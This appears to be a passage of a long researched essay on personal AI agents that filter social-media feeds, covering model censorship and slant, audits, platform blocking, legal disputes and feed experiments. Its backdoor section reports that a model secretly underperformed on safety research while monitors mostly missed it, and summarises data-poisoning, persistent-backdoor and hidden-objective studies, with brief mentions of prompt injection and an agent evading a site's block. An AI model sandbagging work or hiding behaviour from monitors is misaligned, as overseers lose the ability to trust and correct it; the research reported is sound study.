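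In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) further trained censored Qwen models on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China. The models then gave more truthful answers about censored topics, but none of the methods they tested removed every false answer. More encouragingly, when they asked a censored model to judge its own answers, it identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

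Researchers disagree about whether distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, passes on the existing model's censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that CTGT, a company that sells distilled models, got the opposite result. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the model CTGT distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the camps existed.

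CTGT tested only one pair of models, and the receiving model may matter as much as the source. Casademunt and colleagues noticed that a version of R1 distilled into Meta's Llama stated falsehoods much less often than R1, possibly because Llama was uncensored to begin with. Colville and colleagues, whose report had funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built directly on Chinese models struggled to remove the slant. On this evidence, retraining usually reduces a slant but may not remove it.

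### Slant that nobody intended

Choosing an American model does not solve the problem. Ko also tested Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company Nvidia, in a version made for 24 GB graphics cards. The table shows the probability that the unedited model answered yes when asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China.

| Language and script | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| English | 0.03 |
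| Chinese, in the traditional characters used in Taiwan | 0.06 |
| Chinese, in the simplified characters used in mainland China | 0.91 |

The two Chinese versions contained the same words in different characters. Similar statements about other countries showed no such gap. Ko also examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in simplified characters as in traditional ones. The model may simply have learned which opinions usually go with which script. Nvidia had disclosed that it tested the model for unwanted bias only in English.

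Commercial preferences are a more obvious danger for an agent that filters adverts. *DarkBench*, a 2025 test of models from five leading Western companies, found that some of them favoured their own developers' products. Users can easily notice this bias when they ask which chatbot is best, but they are less likely to notice a filter being slightly more lenient towards one company's adverts. There seems to be no published test of whether local filters do this.

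### What is known about backdoors

A slant affects many ordinary answers, so enough tests should reveal it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger occurs, so a model could pass thousands of tests and still have one.

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in every size of model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, this was 0.00016% of the training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the study does not show that 250 documents could create something subtler, such as a preference for one shop.

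Removing a backdoor can be hard. In 2024, Anthropic deliberately trained models with backdoors and then gave them standard safety training, which often failed to remove the hidden behaviour.

Auditors can now find some of these problems. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that searches open-weight models for signs of a backdoor. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and Microsoft warned that it would not catch every type of backdoor.

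Finding the trigger by guesswork is impractical, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $100{,}000^4 = 10^{20}$ possible four-token sequences. Auditors can also miss bad behaviour that needs no secret trigger. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The company said the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts and that its monitors had mostly missed it.

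Albergotti writes that nobody has produced solid evidence that Chinese models contain backdoors that steal data. Thieves have, however, already used malicious add-ons to rob people who run agents at home. A user with limited time should therefore worry about add-ons and updates first.

### Ways to check a model

Developers could publish everything, including the training data. The Allen Institute for AI does this with its Olmo models, some of which fit on a home computer. Open data lets researchers trace a slant to its source, which Ko could not do for Nvidia's model. Nvidia says it used training data generated with Chinese developers' models, but its documentation does not show whether this affected the answers about Taiwan.

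However, no one can read all the data. If someone hid 250 poisoned pages among a billion, an auditor who examined a random million would have only a 22% chance of seeing even one, and might not recognise it. To prove that the published data produced the weights, a user would have to repeat the training, at enormous cost.

Independent auditors have more time and skill than any user, but they may be slow. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that officials hesitated for months before publishing the results. The writer adds that an American and British assessment of Kimi K3 in 2026 showed that governments can publish within days. Even a fast audit covers only a particular version in particular languages, and many home users run a compressed or edited copy that the auditors never tested.

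Users can apply Wheeler's idea to models by having a second model, from an unrelated developer, check a sample of the first model's decisions. Ko's results show that whether this works can depend on the language of the question. Asked in English whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, Qwen would disagree with Nvidia's model, and the agent could alert the user. Both would say yes if the question were in simplified Chinese, so there would be no disagreement to flag.

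Unrelated models are also becoming hard to find. Nvidia has used Chinese models' output, and the House committees say that Chinese developers copied abilities from American models by harvesting their answers. Two models trained on similar web pages and on each other's output could easily share mistakes, so disagreement between them is much more useful as evidence than agreement.

The woman can also test her filter. She could collect posts that criticise one party, make a second set by swapping the parties' names, drop any posts that the swap makes absurd, and mix both sets into her feed. If the filter really hides 5% of one set and 10% of the other, about 435 posts in each would give her an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At the speeds given earlier, a home computer could process all 870 in about five minutes.

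Testing the agent on planted posts may be the best check available to an ordinary user, because it tests the same copy of the model that the user runs, on the task the user wants done. Somebody could publish sets of test posts, and the agent could run them after every update. The test would not find a slant that nobody thought to look for. It would probably also miss a backdoor, because the planted posts would be unlikely to contain the trigger.

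### Making the supplier loyal

Patients and clients cannot fully check their doctors or lawyers either. The law deals with this partly by imposing fiduciary duties, which require professionals to put the client's interests first and make them liable if they don't. Advocates want similar duties for AI agents.

Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* distinguishes agents that "work *for* you" from agents that "work *on* you", and warns that a company's agent could quietly steer people towards products with higher profit margins. In its *Loyal Agents* project, Consumer Reports asks what legal duties agents should owe their users, and plans to test benchmarks that measure loyalty. The benchmarks matter because a user who has lost money through biased recommendations must be able to show that the bias exists.

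The strongest argument for a duty of loyalty is that it doesn't require users to understand the technology. Unlike a ban on specific practices, it also covers disloyalty that nobody has listed in advance.

In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized earlier proposals to make internet companies "information fiduciaries". They argued that a company that makes its money from targeted advertising could not serve its users' interests without betraying its shareholders. This is a good objection, but it applies less to a company that sells only agents.

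With a local, open-weight agent, it may be unclear who owes the duty. According to IANS, Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had no commercial agreement with the Chinese developers whose models they used and had paid them nothing. Someone who downloads a free model at home is in the same position, and could hardly sue a developer in another country. The duty could apply to the company that publishes the filtering app, but a user who assembles the whole system alone would have nobody to hold responsible.

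Paying the supplier is a simpler way to align its interests with the user's. A company that relies on subscriptions loses money when customers leave, so it has less reason to favour advertisers. But a company can charge both users and advertisers, as with ChatGPT's Go tier, which costs money and still shows adverts. Payment also doesn't correct a slant that the supplier unknowingly inherited from somebody else's model.

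Gwern proposes a start-up that would sell subscriptions, accept little outside money at first and leave voting control with its founders. This would protect it from investors who wanted to add advertising. Users would then depend on the founders staying honest.

### Training the model to be its user

Gwern's main, more radical answer is to give each person a model that emulates their own personality, values and preferences, so that the user and the agent are as nearly identical as possible. The usual assistant follows instructions from anyone who can write in its input, which is why prompt injection works. A model that had learned the user's point of view should instead treat a web page that asks for passwords as the user would treat a phishing email.

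The training would work roughly like this:

1. The developer starts with an existing language model and trains it further on the user's e-mails, chats, notes and other writing.
2. Several copies, trained separately, predict what the user would say or do. If they disagree, the agent asks the user instead of guessing.
3. The agent trains on the answer, so that it does not make the same mistake again.
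4. The questions become rarer and harder as the agent learns.

With this method, the developer does not have to decide what is good for people in general, because the agent can ask its own user. The model's values can also drift a little, if the drift is too slow to matter within a lifetime. Gwern claims only that the method "weakly solves" the problem of making an agent serve its user.

The proposal still starts with a model that someone else trained. Gwern's planned prototype would take an existing model with under 100 billion parameters and train it on about a gigabyte of Gwern's text. Further training changes the behaviour that the new data covers, but the experiments with censored and backdoored models suggest that other behaviour can survive. A gigabyte of someone's messages may not cover how to respond to a rare trigger.

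Emulation can also copy habits the user would rather not have, such as clicking on outrage. Gwern's questions could help, because the agent can ask what its user would like to want. But a faithful copy would also share its user's blind spots. In the earlier calculation, two approvals were useful only if the human and the model missed different attacks. A model that imitates the user more closely makes more of the same mistakes, so the second approval adds less.

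Gwern describes the resistance to prompt injection as speculation and has not reported results from the prototype. One proposed measure is how well the model predicts new text by its user. That would show that the model resembles its user, but a model could predict someone's writing very well and still slightly prefer one brand of vacuum cleaner. Testing such an agent for loyalty would require the same planted examples as testing any other model.

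### Compared with the platform's own ranking

None of these methods guarantees that a model is loyal to its user. But a person who rejects the filter for that reason still reads a feed ranked by a company that sells advertising. That company sees what its users do, can change the ranking at any time, and does not usually let them run the ranking software on test posts.

A local filter does better on each of these points. Its user can keep the same weights for years, test them as often as they like and switch to another if the model fails. Most developers of open-weight models also earn nothing when that user sees an advert. But the platform is a known company with a security team, and regulators can fine it, while a home agent may depend on code from unknown volunteers.

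A user who runs a filter still has to trust the platform, which chooses the posts that reach the filter. The filter then adds its own slant to the platform's. But a filter that can only hide posts cannot promote anything of its own, and its user can check what it hides. If it hides 25 of 500 posts a day, she can read all 25 in a few minutes. She cannot check the platform in the same way, because it doesn't list the posts it decided not to show her.

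A model with an uncertain history can therefore be a reasonable choice for hiding posts, provided that it passes some planted tests and keeps a list of what it hides. Shopping with a bank card calls for stronger evidence, because the woman buying the vacuum cleaner could do it herself and not have to wonder whose interests the agent serves.

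## Can platforms shut it out?

To hide a post, a filter has to read it and then change what appears on the user's screen. A browser on a computer allows both, but on a phone or a television, other companies decide what a filter can do, and some of them sell advertising.

### Where an agent can reach the content

| Point of access | Who controls it | What a filter can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Web page in a browser | The browser's maker, through its rules for extensions | Read, hide, reorder or rewrite anything on the page |
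| Official interface for outside programs | The platform | Whatever the platform allows, at the platform's price |
| The platform's phone app | The platform and the phone's maker | Block some advertising servers, but not change the feed |
| Accessibility functions and screen reading | The phone's maker | On Android, read the screen and cover parts of it |
| Television app | The television's maker and the streaming company | Block some advertising servers |
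| Open protocol, such as Bluesky's | No single company, though Bluesky runs most of the network | Build the whole feed |

A filter has the most freedom in the browser because the page is already on the user's computer when the filter changes it. But extensions have to follow the browser's rules, and Google has changed Chrome's. Ad blockers used to be able to examine each request the browser made and cancel it. Under the new rules, called Manifest V3, they have to give Chrome a list of filtering rules in advance, and Chrome does the blocking. Google says this is safer and faster, while critics point out that Google earns most of its money from adverts. Chrome switched off the last of the old extensions in 2025, including the full version of the popular blocker uBlock Origin. Firefox still supports the old method.

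Manifest V3 seems to have done less damage to ad blockers than many people expected. Researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt found in 2025 that blockers built for the new rules stopped about as many adverts as the old ones. The rules matter even less to a filter like Bouncer, which reads posts after they arrive. They also bar extensions from downloading new code, but a user's written instructions are data, so the user can change them at any time.

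Phones are much more restrictive. iPhones and Android phones isolate apps from one another, so a filter cannot change the feed inside the Instagram app. A blocker that controls the phone's network connection can block known advertising servers, but it cannot single out a sponsored post that comes from the same server as family photos, over the same encrypted connection. The simplest solution is to open the platform's website in a browser that accepts extensions, though the user loses any features that work only in the app.

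Android's accessibility functions offer another route. Made for people who cannot see or touch the screen easily, they let one app read the text in another and press its buttons. Android apps can also draw over one another. GreaseTerminator, a prototype built by researchers at Oxford, uses such overlays to cover unwanted parts of other apps, though a covered post still takes up space in the feed. An app with this much access can also read passwords and bank balances. Criminals have used it to do so, which gives Google a good reason to restrict that access. On an iPhone, an app can record the screen with the user's permission but cannot draw over another app.

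Televisions are even harder for an agent to filter. They accept no extensions, and streaming companies encrypt the picture even on the cable between a streaming box and the screen. A blocker on the home network can stop requests to advertising servers, but it can't remove adverts that the streaming company has stitched into the programme. An agent with a microphone could perhaps recognise an advert and mute it.

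Official interfaces can be excellent, but platforms can restrict them or charge for them. In 2023 X banned apps that competed with its own and ended free access for outside programs. Reddit began charging that year, and the developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, closed it after estimating the bill at $20 million a year. An open protocol protects much better against this. Bluesky uses one, so anyone can supply a feed to its users, as the makers of Bonsai and Pilot did. But this helps the woman in the opening example only if her family posts on Bluesky.

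### How platforms fight back

In August 2016 Facebook redesigned its adverts so that blockers could not tell them from ordinary posts. Volunteers working on Adblock Plus found a workaround within two days, and Facebook quickly blocked it. Facebook later scattered invisible letters through the word "Sponsored" in the page's code, but this fools only blockers that read the code.

A platform can also try to detect the filter, using code in the same page to check whether an advert appeared. In 2023 YouTube started warning people who blocked adverts that it would stop playing videos for them.

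An agent that clicks and buys is easier to notice, because everything it does is visible to the site. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, includes an agent that can shop in the user's account. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it.

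Banning accounts may work better than any technical barrier. In 2021 Facebook permanently banned Louis Barclay, who had written Unfollow Everything, an extension that emptied a user's feed by unfollowing every friend, group and page without ending the friendships. A better model can't protect a user from a ban, and someone with fifteen years of photographs and messages on a platform may not risk losing them for a cleaner feed.

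### Changing a page on one's own screen

The law roughly distinguishes between changing what a browser displays and logging in to take automated actions. A filter that hides posts only changes the display. It works on a page that has already arrived, so the platform's computers do no extra work. A shopping agent logs in and acts on the site. Alexandria is somewhere in between, because it scrolls ahead to collect posts before reordering them.

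The German publisher Axel Springer has fought Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, over the first kind for more than a decade. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that offering an ad blocker was not unfair competition. Springer then argued under copyright law that the code of its web pages is a protected computer program, and that the blocker unlawfully modifies it by changing the structure the browser builds in memory.

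The Hamburg courts rejected this argument, but on 31 July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice set aside part of the appeal court's judgment and sent the case back to Hamburg. It held that the appeal court had not examined closely enough which parts of the code have copyright protection, or whether the blocker changes them. No final judgment seems to have followed.

The 2025 ruling did not ban ad blockers. Eyeo can also cite a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which held that software for cheating at a console game did not infringe copyright by changing values in memory without changing the game's code. But if Springer eventually wins, its argument could apply to any software that alters a web page, including Bouncer, translation tools and extensions that enlarge text for people with poor sight.

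### Automating one's own account

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to build a new version of Barclay's tool. In 2024 he asked a federal court in California to rule in advance that Meta could not stop him. He relied on a part of the 1996 US law Section 230 that protects those who give people the technical means to restrict material they find objectionable.

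Section 230 usually protects platforms from their users' lawsuits. If it also protects people who build filters against platforms, it would be a strong legal defence for personal agents. The court did not decide whether it does. It dismissed Zuckerman's case in November 2024 because he had not yet built the tool, which left him free to sue again once he had.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet in November 2025, claiming that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, by letting its agent enter customers' accounts after Amazon had forbidden it.

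In March 2026, Amazon won a court order to stop Perplexity's Comet agent from entering Amazon accounts. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet did so with the user's permission but without Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. The appeals court suspended the order before it took effect.

The main precedent favoured Amazon. In Facebook's 2016 win over a company called Power Ventures, the same appeals court had held that a platform could shut out a third party even if users had willingly given that party their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

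On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals nevertheless threw out the order against Perplexity. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the reasoning:

1. The law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and "whoever" means a person or a company. The agent is a tool.
2. Comet runs on the user's own machine, and the browser there requests the page from Amazon.
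3. The agent sends screenshots of that page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.
4. So the user accesses Amazon, with the agent's help, and Perplexity does not.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

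This reasoning should apply even more strongly to a local agent than to Comet, because no company's server sends the agent instructions. It applies much less well to Muse, Meta's agent. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) describes each copy of Muse as running in an isolated virtual machine on Meta's infrastructure, so Meta's computers presumably contact Amazon's. People usually run an agent at home for privacy, but doing so may also strengthen their legal position in the United States.

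However, the court limited its ruling to hacking law and the facts of the case, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The data company hiQ persuaded the same court that collecting public LinkedIn pages probably wasn't hacking, but a lower court found in 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon might have claims against them instead. Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer over a purchase made through an agent, but it could close their account.

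Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). It then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). No court seems to have ruled on the new complaint yet.

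A day earlier, Amazon had started blocking Muse. Shoppers who used it saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated conditions they had agreed to. The August ruling does not prevent this. Amazon cannot currently use hacking law to punish Perplexity for Comet, but it can still try to block any agent, and the agent's maker can try to get around the block.

### What European law requires

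The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates very large companies that it calls gatekeepers, including Amazon, Google and Meta. Gatekeepers must let users switch between apps and services, and must give users, or a third party that a user authorises, continuous access to that user's own data. That access would help an agent learn what its user has liked or bought, but it does not clearly cover other people's posts, which make up the feed. The European Commission decided in 2024 not to designate X as a gatekeeper.

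The Digital Services Act, which also covers X, requires platforms to label adverts, explain the main factors that determine their recommendations, and avoid designs that deceive or manipulate users. The largest must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose such a feed and keep it, because the apps kept switching them back to the profiled one. Meta said it would appeal.

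These duties help a filter indirectly, because it can look for the mandatory labels and has less to correct in a feed without profiling. But neither act clearly gives users a right to connect their own filter to a platform's feed, which is the kind of access rule Kapoor and colleagues want.

### The platforms' reasons

Amazon has some reasonable objections to Muse. According to Constantin, Amazon told GeekWire that the agent doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse keeps passwords in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Still, a shop will struggle to stop thieves' programs if it can't tell them from customers' agents. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a short piece of text in each request, which seems like a small requirement.

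Platforms can easily block an agent that identifies itself. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, but also wants the right to refuse any that do. This creates a strong incentive to disguise honest agents as the Chrome browser. A rule that agents must identify themselves would work better if large platforms also had to admit those that behave well.

Other people's privacy is also a serious concern. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about 270,000 people used a Facebook app that also collected data about their friends without the friends' consent, and up to 87 million people were affected. Similarly, an agent that sends a user's whole feed to a company's server shares other people's posts without their consent.

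But platforms also use privacy as an excuse. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose browser extension collected the adverts that volunteers saw. Facebook cited a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, but the Commission said the agreement did not require this. The privacy objection is weakest against a local filter, because other people's posts go no further than a device that was going to display them anyway.

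Amazon also argues that a business may choose its intermediaries. Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a service run by Meta, but it fits less well when customers use their own software to read a page the shop has sent them. A refusal from the country's largest online shop is also harder to accept than one from a single restaurant among hundreds.

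Platforms also have commercial motives for shutting agents out. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with adverts (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon made about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and a sponsored listing is of little use to an agent that compares prices across four shops. Meta's position isn't very principled either. It won the Power Ventures case and banned Barclay, but now sends its own agent into another company's shop.

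### Who pays for the content?

Advertising pays for most of what people read and watch online without a subscription. If everyone had a perfect filter, much of that money would disappear. One person's filter has no noticeable effect on that revenue, so each user has a reason to block adverts even if they would all be worse off if everyone did.

There is some evidence that ad blocking hurts publishers. Benjamin Shiller, Joel Waldfogel and Johnny Ryan found in 2018 that each additional percentage point of visitors who blocked adverts reduced a site's traffic by 0.67% over 35 months. They also found that affected sites produced less content, which would explain why visitors left. If the share of visitors who block adverts rose from zero to 20%, traffic would fall by about 13% and only 80% of the remaining visitors would see adverts. The site would then show about 70% as many adverts as before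 (0.87 × 0.80). Ryan worked for PageFair, which sold ways to get round ad blockers, but the result is plausible.

The effects on readers are more mixed. Shunyao Yan, Klaus Miller and Bernd Skiera found in a 2022 study of a news site that people read at least 21% more articles after installing an ad blocker, which is good for readers and might help a publisher that sells subscriptions. The same year, Vilma Todri estimated that ad blockers reduced people's online spending by about 1.45%, partly because they discovered fewer unfamiliar brands. That is a loss for them only if they would have been happy with the purchases.

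Facebook has kept a small random group of users free of adverts for years. Economists, some employed by Meta, asked users how much they would want to be paid to give up Facebook for a month, and those with and without adverts gave similar answers. This is evidence against the view that ordinary adverts make people miserable. The study provides little evidence about scams, or about the hidden promotion that an ordinary ad blocker can't catch but a language model could.

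One reply to the funding objection is that a filter can be selective. An ordinary blocker can already exempt particular sites, but an agent could follow an instruction such as "leave labelled adverts alone on local news sites, and hide anything that tracks me or pretends not to be an advert". Eyeo has tried selective filtering centrally, with a blocker that lets through adverts that meet certain standards. Large companies pay Eyeo for this service, so the filter's maker earns money from adverts, which is the conflict of interest that a personal agent was supposed to avoid.

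Alternatively, the agent could pay for access. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began testing a system that lets sites charge automated visitors for each page. Coinbase published a protocol called x402 that lets software make small payments as it browses.

Facebook earned about $227 per user in the United States and Canada in 2023. Replacing that income would cost about $19 a month, or only about an eighth of a cent per post for someone who sees 500 posts a day. Worldwide, Facebook earned about $45 per user that year.

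Few people would pay $19 a month for something they now get free, and those who would are probably the people advertisers most want to reach. If they stopped seeing adverts, the remaining audience would be worth less to advertisers, so a platform would want to charge them more than the average. Poorer users would still see adverts. The platform or the payment company could also use payments to see what a person reads, unless the person used something like the anonymous system Buterin proposes. Paying per page also rewards any page that attracts clicks, much as advertising does now.

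A monthly subscription avoids that last problem, and Meta has sold ad-free subscriptions in the EU since 2023. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways to fund a social network, including public money, donations and ownership by its members. These would change what a platform has reason to build, but they don't help someone whose friends are all on Instagram today.

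The funding objection is therefore much stronger for a small newspaper than for Meta or Amazon, which could lose a lot of advertising and still operate. It also applies to hiding adverts in general, not to blocking undisclosed promotions or moving enraging posts down the feed.

### When the platform offers the filter itself

Platforms could avoid much of this conflict by letting people tell the feed what they want. Meta has built a system that does this, described in *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026). A user can type a request, speak to Meta's assistant, or tap one of several model-suggested reasons for disliking a post. A language model turns these into a written profile, such as "more cooking, fewer political videos".

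The system then changes the feed in four steps. It adds posts that match the user's stated interests to those the normal ranking has chosen. A small model scores how well each post fits the profile. The system removes posts that score below a threshold, and ranks the rest by

$$s = \alpha \cdot \text{fit} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{predicted engagement}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight given to the user's stated wishes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insulting post has a fit of 0.2 and a predicted engagement of 0.9, while a friend's recipe has 0.8 and 0.4. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, the insult scores 0.69 and the recipe 0.52. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, the insult scores 0.48 and the recipe 0.64. The order changes when $\alpha$ passes about 0.45. Meta sets $\alpha$, and the paper doesn't give its value.

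Meta tested the system for several months on adults in the United States and Canada. People who had it dismissed 1.70% fewer posts and disliked 2.74% fewer than people with the ordinary feed. Offering the suggested reasons without changing the ranking did not significantly improve either measure. These gains are small, but they are averages that probably include many people who never used the controls. The test covered only the suggested reasons, so it does not show how well typed requests work.

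The scoring model is Llama 3 8B, which would fit on an ordinary home computer. On 1,029 examples labelled by people, it found about 75% of the posts that matched a user's wishes, and about 76% of the posts it marked as matches did match. A home filter could probably do as well. Meta's main advantage is that it can search all its posts for something better, while an outside filter can only rearrange or remove the posts it receives. Meta's controls can also work inside the phone app, where outside filters cannot, and they need no installation.

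For many people, that will be more useful than an agent they would never set up. But Xu and colleagues at Meta concede that few users volunteer their preferences, and everyone else mostly gets the ordinary ranking.

The remaining conflict is over adverts. The paper's example requests, such as "less clickbait", are about posts, and none is for fewer adverts. Cheng and colleagues, who also recommend feeds that people can adjust in plain language, warn that a change is unlikely to last if it reduces a platform's advert views too much. Meta can measure that drop and lower $\alpha$ without telling anybody.

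The written profile is also valuable to advertisers. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose their adverts in most countries, and users can give the new system instructions through that assistant. A local filter could follow the same instructions without sharing them.

People who read their feed in a browser can use both Meta's own controls and a local filter. They could ask Meta for more cooking and more news from friends, which only Meta can find, and keep their instructions about adverts, diets and gambling on their own machine. They would still depend on Meta not to block the filter.

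## What does filtering do to the person who uses it?

The woman in the opening example gets the feed she asked for if the platform doesn't block her filter, but she may still be no happier or better informed. She might have asked for the wrong things, or the posts she hides might never have affected her much. The best evidence comes from field experiments that changed people's real feeds and measured how they felt and behaved.

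### A week with fewer hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that works much like a personal filter. They tested it on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 US presidential campaign, and *Science* published the study in 2025.

The extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model picked out the political posts and checked them for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, opposition to working with it, and support for political violence. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. Before the researchers changed anything, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw, or about 17 of 158 posts on an average day.

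The extension left every feed alone for three days. For the next seven days, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts from participants' own political side. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds stayed the same. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed and in a longer one the day after the experiment. The table shows the differences from the control groups.

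| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger, in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of rising hostility between American partisans.

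Still, two points out of 100 is a small change. For users who saw fewer hostile posts, the 95% confidence interval for the day-after result runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in the feed, and the final survey found no significant difference in emotions. Nobody checked whether the extra warmth lasted beyond that survey. The study also included only people who used X on a computer and saw a fair amount of politics there. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary in which Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

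### Longer and larger trials

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the same election, their extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. It applied one of five algorithms to each person's feed, or none for the control group. Two algorithms moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. The other three either added news from reliable outlets or replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties or that both sides might value.

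Averaged over all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points, partly because people cooled towards their own. The result suggests that a changed feed can keep affecting people for months, at least while the change stays in place.

But only three of the ten planned outcomes changed significantly. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. The algorithm that ranked constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower reduced polarization without a significant loss in user experience. It is also the closest of the five to what a personal filter would do.

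Other experiments didn't find an effect on polarization. Trials on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, cited by Stray and colleagues, switched people to chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed fewer like-minded sources. A 2026 study in *Nature* moved X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. These experiments may have found no effect because they changed the order or the sources of posts, while Piccardi's extension targeted the hostile posts themselves.

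Removing offensive posts may also make little difference to people who rarely see them. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials of 100,000 users each on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. In the second, the filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%, yet people visited, read and wrote about as much as before. The trials did not measure how users felt. In the month before the first trial, users viewed about 330 comments each, of which only about two had been reported as hurtful or harmful. That is well under 1%, compared with more than 10% for the hostile posts on X.

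### Filters that people chose for themselves

Researchers or platforms designed the filters in all these trials, and the participants had not asked for them. A filter that people write themselves might be more or less helpful than these, depending on how well they know what upsets them. No published trial seems to have let people write their own filters and then compared their well-being or political attitudes with those of a control group.

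The studies of Bonsai and of feed interviews, described earlier, come closest to answering this question. El Malki and colleagues found that 15 of the 36 feeds people built with Bonsai included an instruction to remove or reduce something, such as "outrage-farming content". One participant enjoyed being able to like a post without worrying about what the feed would do next. But the Bonsai study was small and had no control group, and the feed interview study by Popowski and colleagues measured people's preferences in a single session, not how a feed affected them over time.

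Research on screen time offers some indirect support. El Malki and colleagues describe MyTime, an app that let people limit the apps they considered a poor use of their time. It cut use of those apps by 21% and left use of the others unchanged. People can apparently choose sensible targets among whole apps, though choosing between kinds of posts is harder.

### What people say and what they click

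Suppose a woman tells her agent to hide outrage, then opens the list of hidden posts every night and reads them all. Her behaviour conflicts with her instruction, and the agent has to decide which to follow.

One argument for following people's behaviour rather than their stated preferences is that stating a preference commits them to nothing. People asked about their ideal feed may describe the person they would like to be, or the one they would like the researcher to see. Clicks also capture tastes that people can't put into words. People use engagement-ranked feeds more. El Malki and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter test in which people with chronological feeds saw about 38% fewer posts a day, and Meta experiments in which more chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Two people in the Bonsai study were happy to steer their ordinary feeds by what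 they clicked.

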